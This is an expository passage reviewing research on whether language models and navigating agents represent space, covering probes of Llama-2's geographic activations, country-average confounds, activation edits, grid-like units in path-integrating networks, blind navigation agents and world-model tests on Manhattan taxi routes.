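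Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. Some of these neurons tracked location fairly well by themselves. Switching off one of them in the smallest model worsened the model's predictions most at the codes for tropical climates. Switching off another worsened them most at words such as "Europe" in "one of the oldest cities in Europe".

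Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of such neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial features. The experiment shows that the neurons matter for some geographical words, but a neuron that merely marks places as European would have the same effect as the second neuron. For time, they went further and set one neuron to a range of values, which changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book. They did not try to change a place's location in this way.

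### A rough map from word statistics

Places near each other tend to appear in similar texts, so even simple word counts contain some geographic information. Louwerse and Zwaan showed this in *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), using 50 large American cities and articles from three newspapers. They measured how similar the contexts of each pair of cities were, then placed cities with similar contexts close together on a plane. One axis of the plane correlated with longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and the other with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44.

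Newspaper articles often give the state after the city, which could explain part of the match. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis with counts of how often two cities occurred within five words of each other in a far larger collection of text. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.32. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, the average of their placements correlated with the true positions at more than 0.8, so the text-based map was much less accurate than the students' map. It also had no fixed orientation, since swapping north and south would leave all the similarities unchanged. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) concludes from similar later work that forming a geographical map does not strictly require spatial computation.

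Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But they did not test simple word vectors on their own places, which Barenholtz (2026) has since done in *World Properties without World Models*. One of his baselines, GloVe, has fixed word vectors like fastText's, and he averaged the vectors of the words in each place's name. Another, Wikipedia2Vec, has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. The table covers 5,984 test places that have an article vector.

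| Source of the vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 |

The article vectors have an advantage because each one already identifies which place an ambiguous name refers to, and the list of places also comes from Wikipedia. Even so, they show that fixed word associations can produce most of the R² that looked like evidence for a map. Llama-2's median error is less than a third of theirs, so its activations contain more precise geographic information than the article vectors.

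Barenholtz also examined which words could supply the signal. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western places were closer to the names of American universities. A probe can predict longitude from such associations even though none of the words refers to a position.

### A map made of country averages

A probe can also supply the map itself. Suppose a network has one unit that is 1 for places in France and another that is 1 for places in Japan, and no other information about location. The probe

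longitude = 2 × France + 135.5 × Japan

places every city at its country's average.

| City | True longitude | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| Brest | −4 | 2 |
| Strasbourg | 8 | 2 |
| Fukuoka | 130 | 135.5 |
| Sapporo | 141 | 135.5 |

The probe's squared errors add up to 132.5, compared with about 17,955 from guessing the overall average for every city, so R² is 0.99. The probe would do about as well on new French and Japanese cities. Yet the network does not represent whether Brest is west of Strasbourg, or even whether France is west of Japan. The relative position of the two countries is in the probe's weights, which came from the experimenter's coordinates.

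Real data behave similarly. Barenholtz calculated that predicting the country's true average for every place in it gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the Llama-2 probes. When he replaced each of Llama-2's latitude predictions with the average prediction for that country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93, even though this removed all differences within countries. The names can also reveal the region, because about a quarter of those in the world list came with a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark put first, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

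A probe might locate places using only their countries, without relying on a map in the network. Assigning random labels to individual places, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, would not reveal this, because such a probe cannot memorise individual places. A better control would move whole countries to random positions and keep the layout inside each one. A probe that used only countries would score just as well on this scrambled globe, but one that relied on a map in the network should do worse.

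Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the problem of country averages, and tested it by leaving whole regions out of the probe's training. For each place, their error score is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the largest Llama-2.

| Region left out | Error with the region in training | Error without it |
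|---|---|---|
| One country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| One US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| One New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |

If a network had only a separate, unrelated unit for each country, a probe could not locate places in a country left out of its training data, because it could not learn a weight for that country's unit. Probes on Llama-2 tended to place such a country in the right direction but not at the right position, so the model's activations must contain something that countries share. Gurnee and Tegmark call this result weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features, and they acknowledge that a hierarchy of overlapping regions could also produce it. For example, units for "tropical" and "Spanish-speaking" would help a probe place Peru even if its training data included no Peruvian towns.

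Barenholtz left out whole continents instead, and every method he tested did worse than guessing the average position. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This failure doesn't rule out an accurate map in the model, because a linear probe could fail in the same way even if the activations encoded a perfect globe. Suppose the activations for longitude λ are (cos λ, sin λ), a point on a circle. If the probe trains only on places between 60° west and 60° east, its best linear estimate of longitude is about 64° × sin λ. It then puts a place at 150° east at about 32° east, although the activations specify the longitude exactly.

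The order of places within a country is more informative. Within countries, the original probe's predictions from Llama-2's activations correlated with true latitude at only 0.35. Barenholtz then removed everything that country membership could linearly predict from the activations and trained a new probe on the rest. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, so the original probe had missed a good deal of local geography. The correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 after he also removed what GloVe-style vectors could predict. Llama-2's activations therefore contain some geographic information beyond country labels and simple word vectors, but these tests do not show whether the model uses that information.

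### What newer models know about coordinates

Llama-2 is now several generations old. Researchers cannot probe the internal layers of most leading commercial models, but they can test their outputs. *GPSBench* (2026) asked 14 models to identify places from coordinates.

| Model | Right country (per cent) | Right province (per cent) | Right city (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 72.9 | 23.0 |
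| GPT-5.1 | 81.1 | 61.2 | 12.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 48.9 | 3.6 |

Later models may do better, but the models in these results were again good at coarse geography and poor at fine geography. Small random changes to the coordinates had little effect on accuracy, which is evidence against the models having memorised strings of digits. But the changes would also have little effect on a model that had only learned a coarse table linking the first digits to a country.

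Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used the text vectors that commercial services return to customers. They subtracted the vectors of a few examples at one end of an axis from those at the other end, then ranked other places along the resulting direction. The ranking reflected real geography. Because this method fits no weights, the experimenter has less opportunity to introduce the map, but word associations could still explain the result.

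*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates recall from generalisation by testing descriptions of locations in Los Angeles and London that lie outside the training area. The models it tests receive a special representation of each location as extra input, so their success would not show that ordinary language models have an internal map.

### Moving a city inside the model

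Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether language models use the positions that probes find. They studied DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, which have fewer than two billion parameters. The models' activations matched real distances only weakly under RSA, with an average τ of about 0.2. Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, they found that nonlinear probes predicted positions clearly better than linear ones.

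In their first experiment, they trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the last layer's activations. They then edited an earlier layer so that the probe's reading moved closer to the city's true position. This made the classifier more accurate, while editing in the opposite direction made it less accurate and random noise had no effect. When they edited Tokyo towards the position of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the answer.

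The Tokyo edit is the most informative result, because the scores moved in the direction the new position implies. However, the researchers added the classifier, which is not part of the language model. Its response shows that later layers pass the change on, but the model's own answers might not depend on it.

The second experiment tested the next word GPT-Neo predicted after a prompt such as "Paris is located in the country of". Moving the activations towards the true position raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already performing close to its best, so better positions could help only slightly but worse ones could do much more harm.

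The two edits may also have differed greatly in size. Take a linear probe with weights w and a squared error on one coordinate. If e is the current error and α the step size, one step away from the true position gives

h′ = h + 2αew,  so  e′ = (1 + c)e  with  c = 2α‖w‖²

With c = 0.1, the 80 steps that Chen and colleagues used would multiply the error by about 2,000 when moving away from the true position, but shrink it to almost nothing when moving towards it. The collapse could therefore come from activations far outside the normal range, which would disrupt almost any prediction. A better test would shift each city's represented position to that of another real city and count how often the model outputs the new country.

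### Objects in described scenes

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied positions described in text rather than facts about the Earth. They gave a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the relation is a word in the sentence.

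If the model represents space, the vector for "above and to the right" should resemble the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". For diagonal relations like this one, the average cosine similarity between the vector and the sum was 0.40 in the original activations and 0.99 after Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to a few main dimensions. The spatial pattern thus accounts for only part of the activity, and vectors have much less room to differ in so few dimensions.

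They then asked the model where the object was, and added a relation's vector to the activations just before the model answered. The answer matched the added relation in 446 of 600 cases.

| Added relation | Matching answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the spatial representation when it generates text. But a vector that only made the word "left" more likely would score just as well. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could edit the representation to put the cup to the left of the table, then ask where the table is relative to the cup. If the edit changes the represented scene, the answer should be "right". Tehenan and colleagues also note that their study leaves out distances and movement.

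### Spatial reasoning without written steps

To follow a spatial description, a model has to combine relations and update positions. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three kinds of problem in English, Chinese and Arabic. In relational problems, a model is told, for example, that A is left of B and B is above C, and has to work out where A is relative to C. Orientation problems describe a series of turns and ask for the final heading. Spatial programs give a starting point and a series of operations, such as moves and reflections, and ask for the final position. The models had to choose an answer without first writing out any reasoning.

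These are the English results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the R² of the best layer.

| Problem | Correct answers (per cent) | Probe R² |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 49.0 | 0.37 |
| Orientation | 28.0 | −0.01 |
| Spatial program | 62.0 | 0.40 |

The highest R² for any model and language was 0.46, for spatial programs in Chinese. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had nearly the same English probe scores as Qwen, 0.38 for relational problems and 0.39 for programs, but performed very differently, giving the right answer only 4 and 2 per cent of the time. These rates are far below chance, so Llama probably often failed to answer in the required form.

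An and colleagues tested whether the model uses its representation of position by replacing activations, while it processed spatial programs, with activations that represented a different position. The model's answers shifted towards those for the new position, most strongly when the replacement was in layers 14 to 18. This is better evidence of use than the probe results, because the answers changed in a predictable direction.

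They also used sparse autoencoders to find features related to space and switched off the most important ones. Accuracy on spatial programs fell by 14.5 per cent, while switching off unrelated features made almost no difference. They report a fall of 29 per cent for orientation, but Qwen never got more than 28 per cent of those problems right, so the figure must be relative. That would mean a drop from 28 to about 20 per cent. Guessing gives roughly 25 per cent, so the result is weak evidence about how the model tracks its heading.

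An and colleagues call the representations fragmented because different kinds of problem shared only 12 to 18 per cent of their spatial features. They also call them weakly integrated into the final answers, because the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the last layers. But the chess networks suggest that accuracy may drop because a model has already used the position in its middle layers and then needs only the answer. The modest success rates are more convincing evidence that something goes wrong, though they don't show at which step.

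The study covers only models with seven or eight billion parameters. An and colleagues suspect that written reasoning would help, because the model could reread intermediate positions in the text. Their results therefore do not carry over to current reasoning models, which work through such problems in many written steps.

### Distances, directions and routes

A decodable coordinate is not yet knowledge of distance. London and Paris are about 340 km apart, less than half the median error of the best probe in Barenholtz's comparison, so the decoded map could easily get their distances to a third city in the wrong order. Even exact coordinates require further computation. For two places with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, longitudes that differ by Δλ, and an Earth of radius r, the distance d satisfies

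sin²(d/2r) = sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2)

One degree of longitude is about 111 km at the equator and half that at 60° north, so equal steps along a probe's longitude axis do not correspond to equal distances. To test whether a model computes distances from its map, an experimenter could edit the activations to move Tokyo to Buenos Aires's location, then ask the model how far Tokyo is from Santiago and from Seoul. If the model uses the map, the distance it gives should shrink for Santiago and grow for Seoul.

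A model that represents locations only coarsely can also get directions wrong. Reno, Nevada, lies west of San Diego, California, although Nevada as a whole lies east of California. People often get this wrong, according to research that Louwerse and Zwaan discuss, perhaps because they judge cities by their states. A model that represented only the average location of each state would make the same mistake and could still have an excellent R². Following turns is a further ability. An and colleagues could decode almost no information about heading from models that partly tracked position.

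Routes depend on information that coordinates do not contain. A new bridge between two houses on opposite banks of a river changes the route between them but not their coordinates. A network could therefore represent the position of every street corner in a city correctly and still give a route that crosses the river where there is no bridge.

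## Position and maps in navigating agents

To follow a route, an animal or robot also has to keep track of where it is. Many animals can do this without landmarks by adding up their own movements, a process called path integration. Small errors accumulate, so path integration works best over short journeys, as *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025) explains. Neuroscientists have found brain cells whose activity depends on an animal's position, and several groups have looked for similar units in artificial agents.

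### Place cells and grid cells

A place cell, in the hippocampus, is active when the animal is at one location or a few. A grid cell, in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, is active at many locations, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. To find such cells, researchers divide the floor into small squares and compute a tuning curve:

rⱼ(x) = average activity of cell j while the animal is in square x

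This is a simple encoding model with position as its only feature, so it has the same limits as the transistors' tuning to brightness.

Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells of a module share the same lattice, each shifted by a different amount. Take a circular track with 12 positions, one module that repeats every three positions and another that repeats every four. The code for position x is then

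(x mod 3, x mod 4)

Position 7 has the code (1, 3). A step forward adds one to each number, wrapping around at 3 and 4, which gives (2, 0), the code for position 8. Seven cells are enough for 12 positions, and the rule for a step is the same everywhere. Subtracting the current code from a goal's code, with the same wrapping, gives the steps needed to reach the goal. If the goal is position 10, with the code (1, 2), subtracting (1, 3) gives (0, 3), which means three steps forward.

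*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence that animals use grid cells for path integration. In one experiment, a genetic change in mice disrupted the grid cells but left other position-sensitive cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. This shows that grid cells are needed for the task, but not what they contribute to it.

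### Grid-like units in an artificial agent

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, trained a network to track its own movement around a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. The network received its speed and rate of turning, and learned to output the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. After 15 seconds of movement, its position estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

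In the layer before the output, 129 of the 512 units had grid-like tuning curves. The proportion was similar when Banino and colleagues retrained the network 100 times. No grid-like units appeared without regularisation, such as randomly switching off half of the layer's units at each step of training.

They then built this network into an agent that learned to find goals by reinforcement learning. Whenever the agent reached a goal, it stored the layer's activity there as a "goal code". A second network chose movements by comparing this code with the layer's current activity. To test whether the agent used the goal code, the researchers replaced it with the activity for a random location. The agent went straight to that location and circled it, although there was no goal there. This is good evidence that the agent uses the represented position of the goal, because its behaviour changed as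 the altered code implies.

That experiment is weaker evidence about the grid-like units, because the researchers replaced the activity of the whole layer. In a more specific test, the agent scored 126.1 points on average when they silenced the most grid-like units in the goal code, compared with 152.5 when they silenced other units. The grid-like units therefore seem to matter more, but perhaps only because they contain more information about position, regardless of the shape of their tuning curves.

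### How the training target produces a grid

Banino and colleagues presented the grid-like units as the result of training a generic network to path integrate. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs and training targets. Most learned to track their position to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network counted as having them if just one unit exceeded a threshold.

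| What the network learned to output | Tracked position | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Mostly | No |
| Simulated place cells, each a simple bump of activity | Mostly | No |
| Bumps surrounded by a ring of negative values | Mostly | With certain settings |
| The same, with varied widths and several bumps per cell | Yes | No |

The target that produced grids was the less realistic one, because real place cells have no negative ring. They also vary in width and often have several bumps, as in the last row.

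The ring matters because it gives the target a preferred spacing. In one dimension, take a bump of width σ and subtract a bump that is twice as wide and half as high:

f(d) = exp(−d²/2σ²) − ½ exp(−d²/8σ²)

Any such curve is a sum of waves. The strength of the wave with spatial frequency k is proportional to

F(k) = exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

This is zero at k = 0 and largest at k ≈ 0.96/σ, a wave that repeats every 6.5σ. A simple bump lacks the second term, so its strongest component is at k = 0, which is flat. Units that follow the strongest wave help a network reproduce many shifted copies of the ringed bump. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) explains why such waves combine into a hexagonal lattice when the units' activity can't be negative.

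In this example, doubling σ doubles the spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that the width of the target determined the spacing of the grid. Almost every network had only one spacing, whereas animals have several modules with different spacings. Researchers therefore largely determined the grid when they chose the target.

### The defenders' reply

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues had already replied to Schaeffer's criticism. They argue that the results are what their theory predicts, because grids appear robustly under the conditions it specifies and not under others. A theory that predicts when a pattern will appear is more useful than a claim that it always does, and failures outside the theory's conditions don't count against it.

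The critics answered that the theory fails even within its conditions. In their 2022 experiments, they had trained 1,086 networks with settings for which the theory allows a grid. Only one did at least as well as networks with the most successful target, and two copies of it that differed only in their random starting point did poorly. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues maintain that networks almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it separately.

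Dorrell and Whittington think the brain could simply have the precise settings that the networks need. They see a bigger problem in the ringed targets, because there is no evidence for them in real place cells. They also defend a role for path integration. Networks that only have to encode position with such targets develop lattices at different angles. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, as in a real module. Other models produce several aligned modules without ringed targets, by combining path integration with limits on activity and a reward for telling apart positions that the network would otherwise confuse. Path integration may therefore help explain grid cells, though it is not enough to produce them.

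Sorscher and colleagues also point out that trained networks predict brain recordings better than hand-designed models do. Such comparisons often use linear regression to predict the activity of the recorded cells from the network's units. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that some networks score well because their activity varies in more independent ways, which gives the regression more signals to combine. In a preliminary analysis, networks with more varied activity did score higher.

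None of this shows that a network uses its grid-like units. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* (2023), Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues removed units from a network trained to path integrate. The network needed the units with band-like tuning curves, but not the grid-like ones. According to Dorrell and Whittington, later work suggests that the band-like units track movement along separate directions and that the network builds the grid-like units from them to match its target. The grid-like units would then be like h₂ in the dial network, present but unused. Showing that a unit resembles a brain cell therefore can't replace intervening on the network. The model in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025) path integrates without any grid-like units, so their absence isn't evidence that a network lacks a representation of position.

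### Finding the way without vision

An agent can also know its position without having a map of the walls and openings around it. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) separated the two by giving an agent its position and heading relative to its starting point, along with the location of a goal. The agent moved through simulated copies of real houses without vision or touch. It could step forward 25 cm, turn by 10 degrees or stop. Its reward depended on progress towards the goal, and it was not explicitly trained to build a map.

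In houses it had never visited, the agent stopped within 20 cm of the goal 95.1 per cent of the time. If d is the length of the shortest path and l the length of the agent's path, the efficiency score for a successful attempt is

d / max(d, l)

A failed attempt scores zero. The agent averaged 62.9 per cent, compared with 83 to 84 per cent for the best agents with vision. A simple program that moves towards the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46 per cent, even with advice on whether to turn left or right.

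Wijmans and colleagues then limited the agent's memory to its most recent steps. When the agent could use only the current step, it almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. This is evidence that the agent uses information from many steps earlier, but it does not show what that information is, because shortening the memory removes all older information at once.

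The researchers trained decoders on the agent's memory to find out what it contains. A linear probe identified with 98 per cent accuracy whether the agent had just bumped into something. The agent can infer this when it tries to step forward and its position does not change as expected. A larger, nonlinear decoder predicted which parts of the floor near the agent's path were free of obstacles. Its score was the area that both the true and predicted maps mark as free, divided by the area that at least one of them marks as free. The score averaged 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the memory of an untrained network that followed the same path.

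If both maps mark equally large areas as free, a score of 32.5 per cent means they agree on about half of each area. The decoder could also fill in gaps from what it had learned about houses in general, for instance by adding a parallel wall to complete a corridor. As Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge, the memory alone is not enough to predict places the agent never visited. The untrained control shows that training added information about the layout, but the decoding results do not show whether the agent uses that information.

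### A second agent with the first one's memory

In their most striking experiment, the researchers gave one agent's final memory to another. After the first agent had travelled from S to T, a second agent of the same design, trained separately to navigate with such memories, started at S and had to reach T. It reached an efficiency of 85.0 per cent in unfamiliar houses, and did about as well on the way back from T to S.

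The increase from 62.9 to 85.0 per cent overstates the value of the memory. The second agent did not attempt the routes on which the first had failed, and without those routes the first agent would have scored about 66 per cent. The better comparison is with second agents that received an empty memory or one from an untrained network. They scored roughly 72 per cent, about 13 points less than the agent with the real memory.

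The second agent saved distance mostly by leaving out detours. In a sample of 216 journeys, the first agent made at least one looping detour in 62 per cent, and these detours averaged 8.2 metres. Decoders recovered the first agent's past positions less accurately when those positions lay on a detour, which suggests that the memory keeps mainly what matters for reaching the goal. On journeys where the first agent was inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 32 cm from the nearest point of the first agent's path, and 55 cm on the way back. The second agent therefore crossed some floor that the first had not, but 32 cm is little more than one step. A memory of the route with the loops removed could explain much of the improvement without a full map of the house.

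Changing the transplanted memory changed the second agent's route, which is evidence that the second agent used it. But like a probe, that agent had learned to read such memories, though it output a route instead of a map. The transplant therefore shows that the first agent's memory contains usable information about the house. Limiting the number of steps provided the evidence that the first agent relies on its own memory. Neither experiment tests the decoded map. A direct test would use two copies of a house that differ in one doorway, and swap the agent's memories of them halfway through a journey. If the agent then headed for a doorway that was no longer there, or avoided one that was open, it would be using a representation of that doorway.

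The result may not extend to agents with vision, which have less need to remember walls they can see. Wijmans and colleagues decoded maps from such an agent. The trained network did slightly worse than an untrained one on the same overlap score (40.1 against 42.9 per cent), but better on a measure that weights free and blocked space equally (61.8 against 53.1 per cent).

### Behaviour and decoding in foraging agents

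Detailed analysis of behaviour can show what an agent would have to remember before anyone looks inside its network. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied both the behaviour and the networks of agents in a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares. An agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators, and its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half of their maximum.

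The agents first explored in widening loops, then returned to food patches by fairly direct routes. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices between patches and found that agents preferred patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more food animals, and tended to avoid those where they had met more predators. These choices depend on events that are no longer in view, so the behaviour is evidence that the agents use memory, but it doesn't show that they have a map. The statistical model did not include the distance to each patch, and recently visited patches are probably closer, so part of the preference for them could be a preference for short trips.

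Linear decoders could estimate an agent's position 50 to 100 steps in the past or future from its current activations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as evidence of memory and planning. The evidence for planning is weak, because an agent's present position partly predicts its future position even if it has no plan. For example, an agent near the edge of the world can only move along it or back towards the middle. The Sokoban experiments gave stronger evidence of planning, because editing the decoded plan changed the agent's route.

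Besides learning from rewards, these agents had learned to predict their position relative to their starting point. When agents were trained without this objective, the decoders did no better than chance. Those agents still moved in much the same way, but they performed worse in large worlds, though not in small ones. This suggests that represented position helps over long distances and that much of the foraging does not depend on it, at least not in a form that a linear decoder can read. However, removing the objective changes everything the network learns, so the comparison can't show how a trained agent uses its represented position. Researchers could test this by shifting the decoded position ten squares to the east while the agent returns to a patch it can't see. An agent that navigates by that position should miss the patch by ten squares to the west.

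## Taxi routes in Manhattan and planetary orbits

Someone with an accurate street map can find a way round a closed road. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether neural networks can do the same. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, confirmed that probes could read the taxi's position, and then examined the routes the networks produced.

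Each training route consists of a starting intersection, a destination, a list of directions such as "N, NE, E" and an end marker. The networks never receive a map or coordinates. The real street plan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 connections between them, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi trips. Another learned from 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks.

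All three networks passed the usual tests. Their top choice was a legal turn almost 100 per cent of the time, and the first network found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. Linear probes on the last layer identified the current intersection with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained network.

However, a high share of legal turns can be very weak evidence of an accurate world model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal next move on more than 99 per cent of boards because columns are rarely full.

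### Two tests on three crossings

The street plan is a deterministic finite automaton, meaning a finite list of states with a rule that gives the next state for each permitted symbol. Each state pairs a current intersection with a destination, which gives about 21 million states. If an automaton has no redundant states, the Myhill-Nerode theorem implies that for any two states, some continuation, possibly many turns long, is legal from one but not the other.

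In this example, three crossings, A, B and C, lie in a row from west to east. A one-way street runs east from A through B to C, and a one-way road leads from C back west to A. We ignore destinations.

| Taxi at | Legal next turn | Legal next two turns |
|---|---|---|
| A | East | East, east |
| B | East | East, west |
| C | West | West, east |

The compression test uses two routes that end in the same state. Going east from A leads to B, and so does going west and then east from C. Both routes should allow the same continuations, so the network fails if it allows "east, west, east" after one route but not after the other.

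The distinction test uses two routes that end in different states. Starting at C and going west leads to A, while starting at A and going east leads to B. The next turn can't distinguish these states, because it is east in both cases, but "east, east" is legal only from A. Two scores measure whether the network makes the same distinctions as the map:

recall = share of the map's distinguishing continuations that the network also allows after the first route only

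precision = share of the network's distinguishing continuations that the map also allows after the first route only

Both scores count only the shortest distinguishing continuations. A network that treated A and B as the same place, and allowed "east, east" and "east, west" after either route, would pass the compression test but have a recall of 0 for this pair.

A trained network gives every turn some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if each of its turns has a probability above 1 per cent. For the compression test, they sample 30 continuations after one route, and the network fails if any of them is not allowed after the other route.

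They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones and checked whether the taxi still reached its destination legally. The table includes the same tests on the two Othello networks trained by Li and colleagues, one on random games and one on championship games. The last column gives the share of routes or games that were legal when each of the network's choices had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a random legal move.

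| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal with detours (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8 |
| Taxi, simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97 |

The Othello network trained on random games did almost perfectly, consistent with the results of editing its board. Even the random-walk taxi network had trouble with more extreme detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced three quarters of its turns, it completed 74 per cent of routes if the replacements were random and 51 per cent if they were always the legal turn it had given the lowest probability.

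### What the scores penalise

The tests compare a network with the rules, but training rewards it for predicting the data, and these two aims can conflict. Usually only one route from a given position to a destination is shortest, so a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to any other legal turn. It would then reject most of the continuations that distinguish two places and score poorly on distinction recall.

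Championship Othello has a similar problem, which random games do not. Human players differ in style and skill, and earlier moves contain information about both. A perfect predictor could therefore give different probabilities after two games that reached the same board, and the probabilities of some moves would cross the 1 per cent line. The board alone is therefore not the whole causal state.

The detours are better evidence against these networks because they test only whether the networks' moves are legal. Replacing 1 per cent of moves reduced the share of legal championship-style games from 100 to 66 per cent. The championship network also had far less training data, so we can't tell from the comparison whether human play was the cause.

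The threshold matters too. Balogh and Jelasity call it ad hoc, and designed their chess adversary partly to avoid it. Vafa and colleagues varied it themselves, on a smaller sample. These are the results for the random-walk network:

| Minimum probability per turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 per cent | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
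| 0.01 per cent | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 per cent | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The network's result isn't perfect at any threshold, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that its world model is incoherent at all of them. But at a threshold of 0.01 per cent, the result is fairly close to perfect.

The compression test is also very strict. If the continuations are 50 turns long, 30 of them contain 1,500 turns, and one rejected turn is enough to fail. Suppose each turn independently has a probability q of being rejected. The network then passes with probability

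(1 − q)¹⁵⁰⁰

This is 0.5 when q is about 0.00046, or one turn in 2,200. A network can therefore score 0.50 even if it almost always treats the two routes alike.

### A street map drawn from the routes

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by a network's routes. They had the random-walk network produce routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections, and a program traced each route on the real street plan. Whenever a route took a turn that doesn't exist, the program added a false street in that direction, ending it at whichever point within half a mile let the rest of the route stay legal for longest. The map is full of impossible streets, some of which leave an intersection in one direction and arrive in another, or would need bridges to cross other streets.

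As a control, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and changed the label of a turn in 20 per cent of them, the same share as the network's invalid routes. The map drawn from these altered routes looked much more like Manhattan than the one drawn from the network's routes. They infer that the network's errors are not just occasional mistakes in writing out routes from a correct map.

The control doesn't cover another possibility, that a network has a perfect map but its activations represent the taxi at the wrong intersection, several blocks away. The network would then make a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection and continue from there. To fit the rest of the route, the program may have to draw a street from the taxi's true position to the neighbourhood of the wrong one. In the control, the rest of the route continues from the correct next intersection, so the false street can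 lie on top of a real one. A network that loses its place would therefore produce a worse-looking map than the control, even if every street in its own map were right.

### An accurate map and a lost position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found in *World Modeling in Transformers* that this is largely what happens. Using the same random-walk network, they averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. They then identified the taxi's position 99.7 per cent of the time by comparing new activations with these directions.

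To test whether the network uses the taxi's position, they placed the taxi one turn from its destination, then edited the activations to represent a different intersection, also one turn away but requiring a different turn. The network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases. When the edit used activation directions for random intersections instead, it did so in 8 per cent.

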